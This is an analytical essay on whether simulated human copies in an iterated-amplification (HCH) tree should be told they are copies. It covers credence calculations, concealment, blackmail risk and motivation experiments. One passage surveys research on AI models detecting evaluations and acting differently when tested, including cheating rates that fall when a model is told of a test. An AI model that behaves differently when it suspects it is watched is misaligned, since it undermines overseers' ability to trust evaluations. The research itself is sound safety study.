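In 2016 an online critic suspected that Christiano's ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification, was still open to blackmail, like an earlier plan that relied on a person in a long and bizarre hypothetical. Christiano first answered that ALBA only predicts people in the real world, though he saw a danger that some of the predicted situations would be surprising enough to make people think they were in a simulation. The critic could not see how predicting people in such situations differed from putting them in hypotheticals. Christiano then agreed that ALBA had the same problem. His earlier designs had limited how improbable a person's situation could be, but recursion could make it arbitrarily improbable.

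For example, suppose that at each step down the tree, one question in ten would surprise the person who gets it. After nine surprising steps, the copy at the bottom is in a situation that a real adviser would meet once in a billion working days. Suppose also that he started the day thinking there was a one-in-a-million chance that he was in a simulation, and that a simulation would certainly contain this situation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is in one rise to a thousand to one in favour. A sensible man might then stop work and wonder who was watching him, and an accurate prediction of him would include this.

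Christiano's remedy was to make such situations a normal part of a real person's work:

1. The operators give the person a button that reads "This is weird, I'm probably in a simulation". They expect him to press it in any situation where he would otherwise start behaving oddly.
2. They use the predictor to find situations in which he would press it.
3. They put a real person in some of these situations, much more often than chance would.

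If a real adviser meets such a situation on one working day in a hundred, meeting it raises the odds that he is in a simulation only a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, so he can keep working. Christiano concluded that the person would then have no more reason to suspect a simulation than before.

This works best when copies are only predicted, so that no copied mind ever runs. Then only the real person reads the strange questions, and if he suspects he is a copy, he is wrong. But if copies do run, a copy who presses the button is right, and real sittings can only make him less sure.

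A similar disagreement came up a year earlier about AI predictors that suspect they are in a simulation. Christiano (2015) considered high confidence in this suspicion a failure of learning, because a system that had wrongly predicted a simulation a hundred times should have learned better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, replied that the belief could be true, since a distant superintelligence might really run millions of copies of the system. In that case, a method that removes only false beliefs would not help.

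Hugh could not learn from experience either. Suppose he has read the message on a hundred mornings and gone home each evening. Every copy the operators make the next morning will remember those evenings too.

### Finding the situations in time

Christiano saw a clear path to a solution but said it was not obvious that the approach could work, and that the existing version of ALBA could not handle the problem. One difficulty is finding the strange situations before they do harm. He compared this to active learning, in which a system chooses the examples for which a person's answer would help it most.

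In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, on Arbital, Christiano describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say. The person has time to answer only one himself, and a single unacceptable prediction makes the whole day go badly. Over any run of questions, the predictor's total error exceeds that of an adequate predictor by at most 10 bits, roughly the penalty for once giving the true answer a probability of one in a thousand. Even so, choosing the person's question at random leads to 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years. Christiano doubted that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, and he could reach that figure only for predictors that keep an explicit list of competing hypotheses.

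A single well-chosen question can be very valuable. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a hypothetical predictor that is evenly split between the intended model of the world and a hostile hypothesis under which it is in a simulation. The two might disagree in only a few situations, but the first real answer in one of them would rule out the hostile hypothesis.

Christiano expected trees to be much harder. In his example, a person estimates how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits by asking how many start with 10, then how many start with 101, and so on. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible questions, and one absurd answer far down can spoil the total. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes a way to find errors without checking every branch. The operators compare two predictors at the top of the tree and follow any disagreement down,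 one question at a time, to its source. This assumes that all the questions are safe to show a person, and it would miss a strange situation if both predictors wrongly expected Hugh to stay calm.

The most frightened people may be the least likely to press the button, a weakness Christiano did not discuss. He supposed that the person would press it whenever he was about to behave oddly, but someone who thinks hostile strangers are simulating him has a reason to hide his suspicion.

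### A sentence that is true of everyone

A predictor trained on the original's answers learns how he reacts to the message he read with each question, so the message should be the same in training and later use.

The message "You may be the original or a copy" can be true for both the original and his copies. "You are a copy" is false when the original reads it in training, and he knows it is false. "You are the original" is true when he reads it, but false for every copy who is run later and reads it.

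A rehearsal for disclosure is limited because Hugh has to pretend to be a copy. This last message also avoids this problem, as long as he really cannot tell whether he is the original or a copy. His answers then show how he works when he is unsure, and the copies will be unsure when they work too.

Each person can be truthfully unsure whether he is a copy only if copies are run during training. If the operators collect the original's answers before anyone can run a copy, he knows that he is the original, and a message saying he might be a copy is untrue. The operators could start by running a few copies in the same situations and add more later.

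If every copy is only predicted and predictions have no experiences, Hugh can work out that he is the original. The message "You are the original" would then deceive nobody, so the operators might as well use it.

### How many real sittings it takes

Suppose a situation arises in *n* run copies and *r* real sittings, and nobody in it can tell which he is. There are *n* + *r* positions, and the original occupies *r* of them. If each person gives every position equal weight, then

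credence in being the original = *r* / (*n* + *r*).

Credence here means degree of belief. With 1,000 run copies, it rises slowly as the operators add real sittings:

| Real sittings | Credence in being the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 667 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

In the early design on Arbital, a person answers about one question in a hundred himself. If every prediction of his other answers involved running a copy, each reader would have about a 1% chance of being the original person. This holds only for the version whose training questions resemble those in real use. With random training questions, anyone who received a sensible question could be almost certain that he was a copy.

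The 1% is an average, so the original may never face a rare situation. If the situation arises ten times, with a 1% chance each time that he will face it, there is about a 90% chance that he never does. The message can still be honest if the operators draw lots fairly each time, because he then has a real chance of facing the situation, whatever the outcome.

The original's memory could also reveal who he is. If the operators make all 1,000 copies on the first morning, the copies remember no earlier sittings, but on his second day the original remembers one and knows he is the original. To keep him unsure, the operators would have to copy him again before each sitting. With ten sittings, they could make 100 copies each morning. The 101 people who start work on a given day would share the same memories, and each would have a credence of about 1% that he is the original.

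In the full ten-level tree, leaving each person truthfully unsure would take far too much of Hugh's time. For each of the 1,111,111,110 copies to have a 1% credence in being the original, Hugh would need about 11.2 million real sittings, or roughly 30,700 years. For 50%, he would have to work as many days as all the copies together, which defeats the purpose of having them. A thousand sittings would take him almost three years without a day off and give each person only about one chance in a million of being the original, so the message would hardly differ from telling the copies what they are.

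### Should every position get equal weight?

The best-known argument for equal weighting is in the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is safe in a base on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, where the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is himself, and should therefore surrender.

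Elga's principle is that two positions deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them cannot tell them apart. A position is a particular person at a particular time, so the principle also covers repeated sittings by the same person. Hugh can still dismiss a sceptical story, such as that he is a brain in a vat, until he has good reason to think that people with exactly his experiences exist elsewhere in his world.

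Elga argues that Hugh cannot tell from his memory of being Hugh whether he is the original or the duplicate, because the duplicate has the same memories.

That gives Hugh a reason to be unsure but not to be exactly 50% sure, so Elga adds an argument with a coin. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version, they let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

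Now let *a* be the credence Al would have in being Al if both men woke whatever the coin did. Heads and being Al then has probability 0.1*a*, and tails and being the duplicate has probability 0.9(1 − *a*). When only one of them wakes, these are the only possibilities left, so

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* = ½.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this is circular. Al does learn something relevant, because he is no longer sure who he is, and his identity now depends on the coin. If he had started out 90% sure of being Al, the left-hand side would be 0.09/0.18, so his credence in heads should rise to 50%, which is consistent. His credence stays at 10% only if he already thought the two identities equally likely. Elga told them by email that his claim about the coin could be taken as a premise that is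 appealing in itself. Azhar and colleagues do not find it appealing, but they still think equal weighting is a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the default too. Weatherson argues that a roulette player has good reason to give each number the same precise probability, but a man who wonders whether he is a duplicate is simply ignorant, which does not justify a precise figure. Treating the two possibilities alike only requires giving both the same range, which could be 40 to 60 percent or even 0 to 100. Weatherson adds that with infinitely many duplicates, equal probabilities would each have to be zero, yet together they should add up to one. This is a problem for the ideal version of HCH, in which chains of questions need not end, though any real tree would be finite.

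The operators can stay honest without settling this dispute. They can write "101 people are reading this today, and one of them is the original", which is true however likely Hugh thinks it is that he is the original. But to predict his behaviour, they need to know how he will use the count.

The dispute is harder to avoid if nobody knows whether predictions have experiences. Suppose there are 99 predictions and one real sitting, and Hugh thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictions are conscious. If he keeps that 10% and divides it equally among the 100 positions, he will be about 90% sure that he is the original. If he also weights each possibility by the number of people it contains, he will be only about 9% sure. Philosophers defend both methods. Elga's principle does not settle which is right, because it applies only to positions in the same possible world.

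### The benefits and costs of both policies

Leaving a copy truthfully unsure keeps most of the practical benefits of telling him. The man with the 200-patient question can have the handbook, his depth in the tree and the list of earlier questions, provided that real sittings come with the same material. If his answer always goes to the copy above, he can also write for a reader who thinks like him. He would probably write much the same answer as a copy who had been told.

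On questions of value, the advice depends on how likely each person thinks he is to be the original. Everyone gets the same message, so the machine returns what the original would say after reading it, but reading it may change his answer. In the earlier example, Hugh valued a year of a patient's life at $50,000 as the original and $100,000 as a copy. If his figure moves in proportion to his credence that he is the original, at 1% he would say $99,500 and favour testing the $80,000 drug. At 50% he would say $75,000 and oppose testing it, as he would on an ordinary day. The advice changes at 40%, which would take about 667 real sittings for every 1,000 copies. The original Hugh's own figure would also shift, which need not happen under either of the other policies.

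His doubt also exposes him to threats. A man who is sure he is the original need not fear for his own safety when someone threatens to torture his copies. If he is unsure, anyone who controls the copies being run and can get a message to him can pressure him by threatening them, which brings back the critic's worry about blackmail. Elga was uneasy about a related consequence. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making hundreds of brains in his own mental state and arranging to have them tortured if they surrendered. The defence force could then make thousands that would be tortured if they did not surrender, and he could reply with millions.

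Uncertainty also may not reduce the total dread. Suppose the operators delete every run copy in the evening, and each person's dread is proportional to his chance of being one. Each of the *n* + *r* people then feels *n*/(*n* + *r*) of the full amount, so the total is *n*, the same as if the operators had told the *n* copies and reassured the original. The policy would then only move some of the dread from the copies to the original. But people may not react in proportion, and a man who thinks he has an even chance of going home might cope much better than one who knows he will not. Hugh could also agree to the uncertainty beforehand, as patients in a drug trial do, though whether that makes it acceptable is a separate question.

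The policy looks most useful for the few questions where knowing whether they are a copy would distort a person's judgment. If 1,000 places in the tree involve putting a value on life, the original could spend a few years filling as many of them himself. The operators could simply tell the copy with the 200-patient question that he is a copy.

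## Could a copy be kept from working it out?

Concealment works only while the copies believe that they are the original, so it depends on whether an intelligent man with a whole day to think would see through the deception. The other two policies don't depend on this. A copy who has been told that he is a copy has nothing left to discover. A copy who has been told that he may be either could still find clues that settle the matter, but they wouldn't show that anyone had lied to him.

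Nobody has tried this on a copy, and Christiano's remarks on the subject are brief. The rest is reasoning about what a copy would notice, which we can organize with Bayes' rule. Hugh begins the day with some belief that he is a copy, and its strength depends on what he knew when the operators copied him. Noticing things that copies notice more often than the original does should then strengthen that belief. If the machine only predicts Hugh, there may be nobody to find out, but an accurate prediction of his answer must still reflect any suspicion he would feel.

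### What he knew before the copying

Christiano is probably the worst person to copy if the copies must not work out what they are. He wrote the essay on Arbital in the first person, so the machine it describes predicts Christiano himself. A copy of him who found a machine that returned his own considered answers would remember having designed it. Anyone else who had read about HCH would recognise the arrangement almost as quickly.

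A person who has never heard of HCH may still have seen films about copied minds. He would also remember being scanned, because the operators would presumably need a detailed scan of his brain to copy him, and every copy's memories would stop at that scan. If Hugh remembers lying down in a scanner and then finds himself at a desk, he will wonder how he got there. The operators could have the original walk to his office after the scan, and emulate the same walk for each copy. The original and the copies would then remember the same morning, but they would all still know that somebody had just recorded their brains in unusual detail.

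### A machine that answers at once

The person in Christiano's 2012 proposal would have an obvious clue, because nobody in the ordinary world has an apparently infinite computer. Christiano expected him to realise early on that he was in a hypothetical, and perhaps to change his moral views as a result.

HCH is different because the original has the machine too, so Hugh can't infer from its presence that he is a copy. The replies can still make him suspect that copies exist, because they will have his abbreviations and habits of rounding. He could use one of his ten queries to ask what the machine had for breakfast. If the answer matched his own breakfast, he would know that the machine contained a very good model of him as he was that morning. If he then asked "Are you a copy?" and the reply was "No", he would learn that a copy of him would deny being one, and that his own certainty was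 weak evidence. The original could run the same test and get the same replies, so he might have the same doubt.

A copy could work out what he is from how quickly his answers arrive. Operators can pause a copy until an answer is ready, so it will seem instant to him however long it takes, but they cannot pause the original Hugh. Nine levels of copies work below him, each for a day, so even if every copy sent all his questions at once, the machine would have to run nine days of thought in sequence. To answer the original within a second, it would have to run the copies about 780,000 times faster than a living brain. With a slower machine, the original would remember waiting for answers, and a copy with the same memories who suddenly got instant answers would have good reason to wonder why. The operators could make the copies wait as well, but that would use up part of each copy's day.

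### Questions that no client would ask

A foundation asks the original for advice about a drug trial. The copies get whatever another copy typed into the machine, and the Arbital essay gives several examples of what Christiano would type. To find out whether white wins a chess game, he would ask about the position after each possible move. To find the best proposal of some kind, he might ask separately for the best one that starts with "a" and the best one that starts with "b". He could hand over a file of up to a gigabyte containing an unfinished computation, and the recipient would advance it by one step and pass it on. He would also ask whether his next action might introduce an error.

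These requests are reasonable to type into a machine but bizarre to make of a professional adviser. A copy would probably recognise their style, because he has been typing similar questions all day.

Christiano's first procedure for training a predictor had a related problem, because a meaningful question, supposedly drawn at random, would look "fishy" to the person answering it. He connected this to problems Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised about his earlier definition of enlightened judgment. Similarly, the predictor could be right about 99.999 percent of random questions but wrong about every question anyone really asked.

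His second design changes the draw:

1. The log from which the predictor learns has two kinds of entry, a question with the person's answer and a question alone. A 0 or a 1 in front shows which kind follows.
2. To get a training question, the operators put a 1 at the end of the log and have the predictor guess what question comes next.
3. The person answers the guessed question with the machine's help.
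4. The operators pick at random one of the questions that the machine has just answered in real use or for the person in step 3.
5. They then toss a coin. On heads they log the guessed question with the person's answer, and on tails they log the question from step 4 alone.

The predictor learns from the question-only entries what people ask the machine, so its guesses come to resemble real use. If the original gets questions about chess positions and sample sizes as often as his copies do, neither he nor they can infer anything from those questions about whether they are copies. Christiano later proposed a button for strange situations, which extends the same idea to rarer surprises.

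This remedy would help concealment a good deal, but it covers only the questions. A copy could still notice an instant reply or remember a scanner. The original would also spend part of his time on fragments that had no client, and he would want to know why. The operators could truthfully say that his answers train a prediction program, but he would then know part of what they were trying to conceal.

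### Messages from other copies

In the basic scheme, a copy reads the question from the copy above him and the answers from the copies below. The operators do not write these messages, so they cannot be sure what is in them. An answer might mention "the copy who asked me this", or a question might open with "same format as last time" when the copy reading it remembers no last time.

If one copy worked out what he was, he could also tell the others. A sentence in his answer would reach the copy above him, and a sentence in each of his questions could reach everyone below. The man with the 200-patient question has 1,111,110 people below him. In the stronger version that Zhu describes, where copies share a memory, a single note could reach the whole tree.

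On Arbital, Christiano considered what he called a virus, an answer like the brainwashing one cousin_it imagined. He thought it unlikely, partly because he can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't reply to those with a complicated virus. But he added that harmful effects could spread through a network of related questions even if they didn't copy themselves perfectly. The news that the reader is a copy might spread more easily than a virus, because it is true and the reader can look for evidence of it.

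To guard against bad answers, Christiano could ask, before reading one, whether looking at it would lead him to make a mistake. A similar check could search for hints about copying, but a copy who does the checking has to know what he is looking for, so he can't be one of the deceived. Operators reading the answers themselves, at a minute each, would need about 2,100 years for the full tree. A language model could do it much faster, but it would have to remove the hints without leaving gaps, since half a missing sentence would give the reader a new clue. Christiano compares his own checks to computing in the presence of errors, where a correction step helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces.

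### From a hunch to one chance in three

Suppose a copy starts the day thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is a copy. He then receives the 200-patient question, with no client's name and no reason for asking. Suppose also that every copy at his level gets questions like this, but that only one in 500 of the original's questions look this way. The evidence is then 500 times likelier for a copy. His odds of being one go from 1 to 999 up to 500 to 999, and his degree of belief becomes

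500 / (500 + 999) ≈ 33%.

One odd question has taken him from a passing thought to one chance in three. If he then noticed something else that was ten times likelier for a copy, and unrelated to the question, he would be at 83 percent. The starting figure matters just as much:

| How many times likelier the evidence is for a copy | Belief if he starts at 1 in 1,000 | Belief if he starts at 1 in a million |
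|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 500 | 33% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 0.5% |

If a man starts the day thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is a copy, the operators can keep his estimate from rising above 1 percent only if everything he notices that day, taken together, is at most about ten times as likely for a copy as for someone who isn't one. That would be hard, because the questions he is asked could exceed that limit on their own.

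The calculation assumes that Hugh considers whether he is a copy. People seldom ask whether they are the person they remember being, and if Hugh is busy with a sum, he may assume that a strange question came from a client in a hurry. A defender of concealment could reasonably argue that most copies would do the work without considering whether they were copies.

AI language models can often tell when someone is testing them, which is some evidence of how readily a mind suspects an artificial situation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. Models also suspect tests without being asked about them. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic, reviewing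 its model Claude Mythos 5.2, connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three other Claude models, but finds the true rate unclear. Evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change in performance when they merely told models that they were in an evaluation. In a tentative test of Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a similar line cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. Models' suspicions can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.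 The comparison with Hugh is loose, because models have read about AI tests in training, which makes them more like an original who knows about HCH. A model that suspects a test is also not wondering which of several identical people it is.

### A billion chances to notice

Suppose the operators do extremely well, and each copy has only a one-in-a-million chance of working out what he is. In the full tree, the expected number who do so is

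1,111,111,110 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,100.

About 1,000 of the copies that found out would be on the lowest level and 100 on the level above. If each copy's chance of finding out were independent, the probability that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸². For a 99 percent chance that none found out, the operators would have to reduce the risk for each copy to about 1 in 110 billion.

Copies of one person would not fail independently, though, because they share memories and habits of attention. If the clock on the wall sticks once an hour, Hugh's copies will tend to all notice it or all miss it. They differ mainly in the questions and answers they receive, and in small random variations that arise as the emulations run.

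This leaves the average at 1,100 but changes the likely outcome. In the middle row below, the copies are divided into groups of 10,000, and all the copies in a group receive the same question and react in the same way.

| How the copies' discoveries are related | Chance that anyone finds out | Typical number if someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy independent | Practically certain | 1,100 |
| Groups of 10,000 react alike | 11% | 10,000 |
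| All copies react alike | 0.0001% | 1.1 billion |

A real tree would probably have some of each. A clue in the room or in Hugh's memory could expose the secret to nearly every copy at once, while a clue in a question would affect only the copies that received it. Operators who need every copy to stay deceived would want the discoveries to be as correlated as possible, but one oversight could then reveal the secret to the whole tree. Operators who can tolerate 1,100 copies finding out, perhaps because most would finish their work anyway, might prefer the discoveries to be scattered.

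The similarity of the copies does make some testing easier. If the operators put one copy in the room for a day and he ignores the clock, most of the others probably will too. The effect of different questions is harder to test because there are so many of them. If 1,000 copies with randomly chosen questions all failed to notice anything, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, more than three million copies in the full tree would work out what they are. To confirm a one-in-a-million rate, the operators would have to run about three million test copies and deceive all of them.

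### What it would take to keep the secret

The simplest way to keep a copy from working it out is to choose an original who has never heard of amplification trees. If he starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that he is a copy, evidence that is 500 times more likely if he is one would raise that chance to only 0.05 percent. But this rules out the people who best understand the job, and the operators could not rehearse the plan with the man they chose or ask him to agree to it. He would also have to stay ignorant while he used the machine every day. If he picked up hints over a year, every copy made after that would start with them. Once the public knew about the tree, suitable candidates would become scarce.

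If Hugh already knew too much, the operators could use a scan from before he learned it, provided one existed. A copy from a five-year-old scan would know nothing of the last five years of medicine and would be wrong about the date. The operators would have to keep recent research out of his questions, since a drug he had never heard of that already had five years of published trials would be hard to explain. The foundation would also get the judgment of a younger man. If Hugh had spent some of those years caring for a dying parent, his view of what a year of a patient's life is worth might have changed a lot.

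Editing the copies' memories would avoid the problem of age, but nobody knows how to do it to an emulated person. The closest work on language models is much simpler. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Hugh's knowledge of the plan would be tied to many other memories, such as why he took the job and what he told his wife about it. If the operators removed only the plan, a copy might notice the gaps, and if they filled the gaps with invented memories, he could catch a contradiction. The original would still remember everything, so he and his copies would no longer start from the same state of mind, and the fidelity argument for concealment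 would be much weaker.

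## What being told does to effort and the quality of answers

Learning that he is a copy could make Hugh work better, because he would understand how his piece fits into the whole and know that somebody needs it. But he might do worse if the day feels unreal and he knows his advice will be presented as another man's. He might also put in less effort because he has a shorter future and shares responsibility with a billion others.

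No human copies exist, so researchers cannot directly test how being told affects their work. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers described the same dull task to people in different ways, and from trials in which people or language models worked on parts of a problem.

### Work that somebody needs

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs, to click on the exact centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image. One group learned from a training video that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. The second group's video called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. The third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that their work would not be recorded. Pay started at 10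 cents for the first image and fell with each later one, down to 2 cents. Participants could stop after any image.

| What the workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were finding tumour cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Their work would be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

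Knowing the purpose made people do more work, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Workers who knew their work was for nothing labelled about as many images as the group with no stated purpose, but they were 7.2 percentage points less accurate in an analysis of individual images.

The drop in accuracy may have little to do with meaning. People who know that nobody will look at their work have a reason to be careless, and in a survey afterwards the third group rated the job no less meaningful than the second group did. The accuracy figures also leave out everyone who quit before finishing an image, and more people quit in the third group. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the quitters would have done worse than those who stayed, in which case the true drop in accuracy was larger.

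A copy who reads the 200-patient question with no mention of a foundation or a drug is much like a worker clicking on "objects of interest", except that the worker can leave whenever she likes and has no reason to doubt who she is. So the experiment bears on whether to tell a copy what his question is for, which the operators can do without telling him that he is a copy. It also suggests that the tree might gain little from his knowing the purpose, since each copy gives only one answer and its accuracy matters more than its length. It might still help if it kept him checking his work for longer.

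In an earlier laboratory study, *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 104 students to find pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters, at 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after it. Students completed an average of 9.03 sheets when the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it under their name, 6.77 when he put the sheets on a pile unread, and 6.34 when he shredded them on the spot. The difference between the pile and the shredder was not statistically significant, so most of the drop seems to have come from the experimenter not looking at the work.

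In their second experiment, 40 students built identical Lego figures for a fee that fell with each one. Half saw their finished figures line up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, then handed back the pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. Faster builders made many more figures than slow ones when the figures stayed on the desk, but speed made little difference when the experimenter kept undoing the work. If that holds more widely, operators who copied an unusually able person would lose more if the copies found the work pointless.

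Ariely and colleagues also warned that splitting a job into specialised parts can backfire, because workers no longer see what their effort leads to. An amplification tree splits work about as finely as possible. But a copy's operators keep his answer and may delete him, whereas the students went home with their pay and the experimenter destroyed what they had made. Knowing that someone will read his answer might be enough to keep a copy working, or it might matter very little to him if he expects to be deleted. A copy who thinks he is the original also expects someone to read his answer, so he has this motive too.

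Neither experiment measured quality. The Lego result rests on 20 people in each group, and there seems to be no direct replication of it. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated another well-known study of Ariely's and failed to replicate its finding about deadlines and performance. That failure isn't direct evidence about the Lego result, but it is a reason to want larger experiments. Chandler and Kapelner ran a larger one, and its results broadly agree with the Lego result on the amount of work people do.

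In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) had 9,861 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with more than 500 people in each of 18 groups. Three psychological treatments, one of which stressed the significance of the task, raised effort by 15 to 21 percent compared with workers who got only a flat fee. A bonus of one cent for every 100 points raised it by 33 percent, so a sense of purpose helped, but less than a small payment did. Workers also tried less hard when the bonus would arrive two or four weeks later. A copy who expects the operators to delete him tonight would not expect to receive such a bonus at all.

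### Work with nothing in it for him

A copy who believes he is the original expects to collect Hugh's fee and enjoy Hugh's reputation, while one who knows he is a copy sees both as someone else's. Researchers have often compared people who play for real money with people who only imagine it. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies of no, low or high payments and found that the most common result was no effect on average performance. Where money did matter, introducing a modest payment tended to make more difference than raising a modest payment to a large one.

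The effect of payment depended heavily on the task. In one study, people had to recall a list of 28 checks that accountants make. Those paid for each correct item remembered 12.0, while those paid a flat fee remembered 9.8. The incentive hardly improved their ability to recognise the items on a new list, however. In another study, people used a formula that was right 70 percent of the time to help predict which students would win honours. Unpaid people mostly followed the formula and got 66 percent right, while paid people tried to beat it and got 63 percent.

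Lower motivation might therefore do little harm to the 200-patient calculation. If Hugh knows the formula, he will probably get it right even when bored, and if he doesn't, trying harder may not help much. Lower motivation would do more harm in work that takes patience, such as checking a long list of trial results for a mistake.

Payment often made answers less variable even when it left the average unchanged. Camerer and Hogarth cite a study in which higher stakes halved the standard deviation of people's valuations without moving the mean. This could be important for a tree. Suppose an estimate spoils the answer above it when it is off by more than a fixed amount, equal to four standard deviations of a motivated copy's errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution, about one estimate in 16,000 does damage. If losing interest doubles the spread without changing the average, the limit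 is only two standard deviations away, and about one in 22 does.

Imaginary stakes can also change what people choose. When experimenters offered people a juicer, chocolate or a calculator, 31 percent said they would buy, but only 9 percent bought when they had to pay. People dividing money between themselves and a stranger usually kept substantially more when the money was real. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people like to appear generous and willing to take risks, but act that way less when it costs them money.

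This gives some support to the fidelity argument for concealment when Hugh's reputation is at stake, since a copy who knows he has no reputation to lose might recommend something that takes more courage than Hugh has. The evidence applies less well to the question of how much a year of a patient's life is worth, because the patients have just as much at stake whoever answers, and neither the original nor the copy has anything personal at stake.

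Camerer and Hogarth's review is limited because they mostly used studies they happened to know of, and they told readers that they could treat the paper as an informed essay. Unpaid laboratory volunteers are also an imperfect comparison, because a copy who knows his position has lost his whole former life as well as the pay.

### Working on a fragment

One argument for telling every copy is that people should divide work better when they understand the arrangement. Participants in the trials closest to an amplification tree did understand it and still found the work hard.

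*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a late-2018 experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so one person might have solved most or all of the 40 in the same time. However, they did not run that comparison rigorously, and the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems.

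The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which none of them could find in ten minutes. One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began labelling their notes so that later players could see what to skip. This suggests that a copy depends heavily on how well the copy above him has framed the question, whatever either of them believes about himself.

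The player also said the relay felt a lot like collaborating with oneself across time, which is about as close as ordinary people get to working with their own copies. But the player's partners were strangers, and a copy with a whole day is under much less pressure than the player was.

More explanation does not always help, either. In a related study the organisers mention, people passed on strategies for using a tool. Attempts to explain why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they experimented less.

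The relay was a chain, but Ought's later trial, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used a tree. One employee would read a film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, supported by smaller claims and short quotations. A second employee added quotations against the claim. Participants then judged single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

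Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the combined judgments classified 69 percent of the claims correctly, but Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, and two other rules gave 59 and 55 percent. Participants disagreed widely about the same step. That would be less of a problem among copies of one person, but copies would also be more likely to share a mistake.

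One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", and only the rest of the review showed that they were older. In eight of the nine false claims that got through under one of the rules, participants had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. A copy of Hugh could make the same mistake even after reading a full account of what he is, because that account wouldn't include the rest of the review.

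An experiment with language models gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when the parts of a question are answered separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 study of models that are now long out of date, found that a model that split up a question and answered all the parts together was right 85.6 percent of the time. When it answered each part in a fresh context, without access to the other parts, it was right 81.8 percent of the time.

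Context can also improve an answer without making anyone try harder. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment in which accounting students did substantially better on a probability problem when it used accounting terms instead of abstract labels. The change in wording helped about as much as higher pay did. Similarly, a copy who knows that the 200 patients are in a relapse trial, instead of receiving two bare numbers, may remember that some will drop out.

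None of these fragment trials compared people who understood the arrangement with people who didn't. They show how much a narrow view can hurt performance, but not how much of that loss a copy could avoid by knowing his role.

### Colleagues who are oneself

When a copy is told that he is one, he also learns that his colleagues are copies of him. This may make him trust them more, but the one experiment that comes close to testing this, on language models, gave mixed results.

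Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models from four companies play a 20-round game in pairs. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 percent before the two players split it equally. The researchers told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to pursue the common good and others to maximise their own score, and ran 100 games for each combination.

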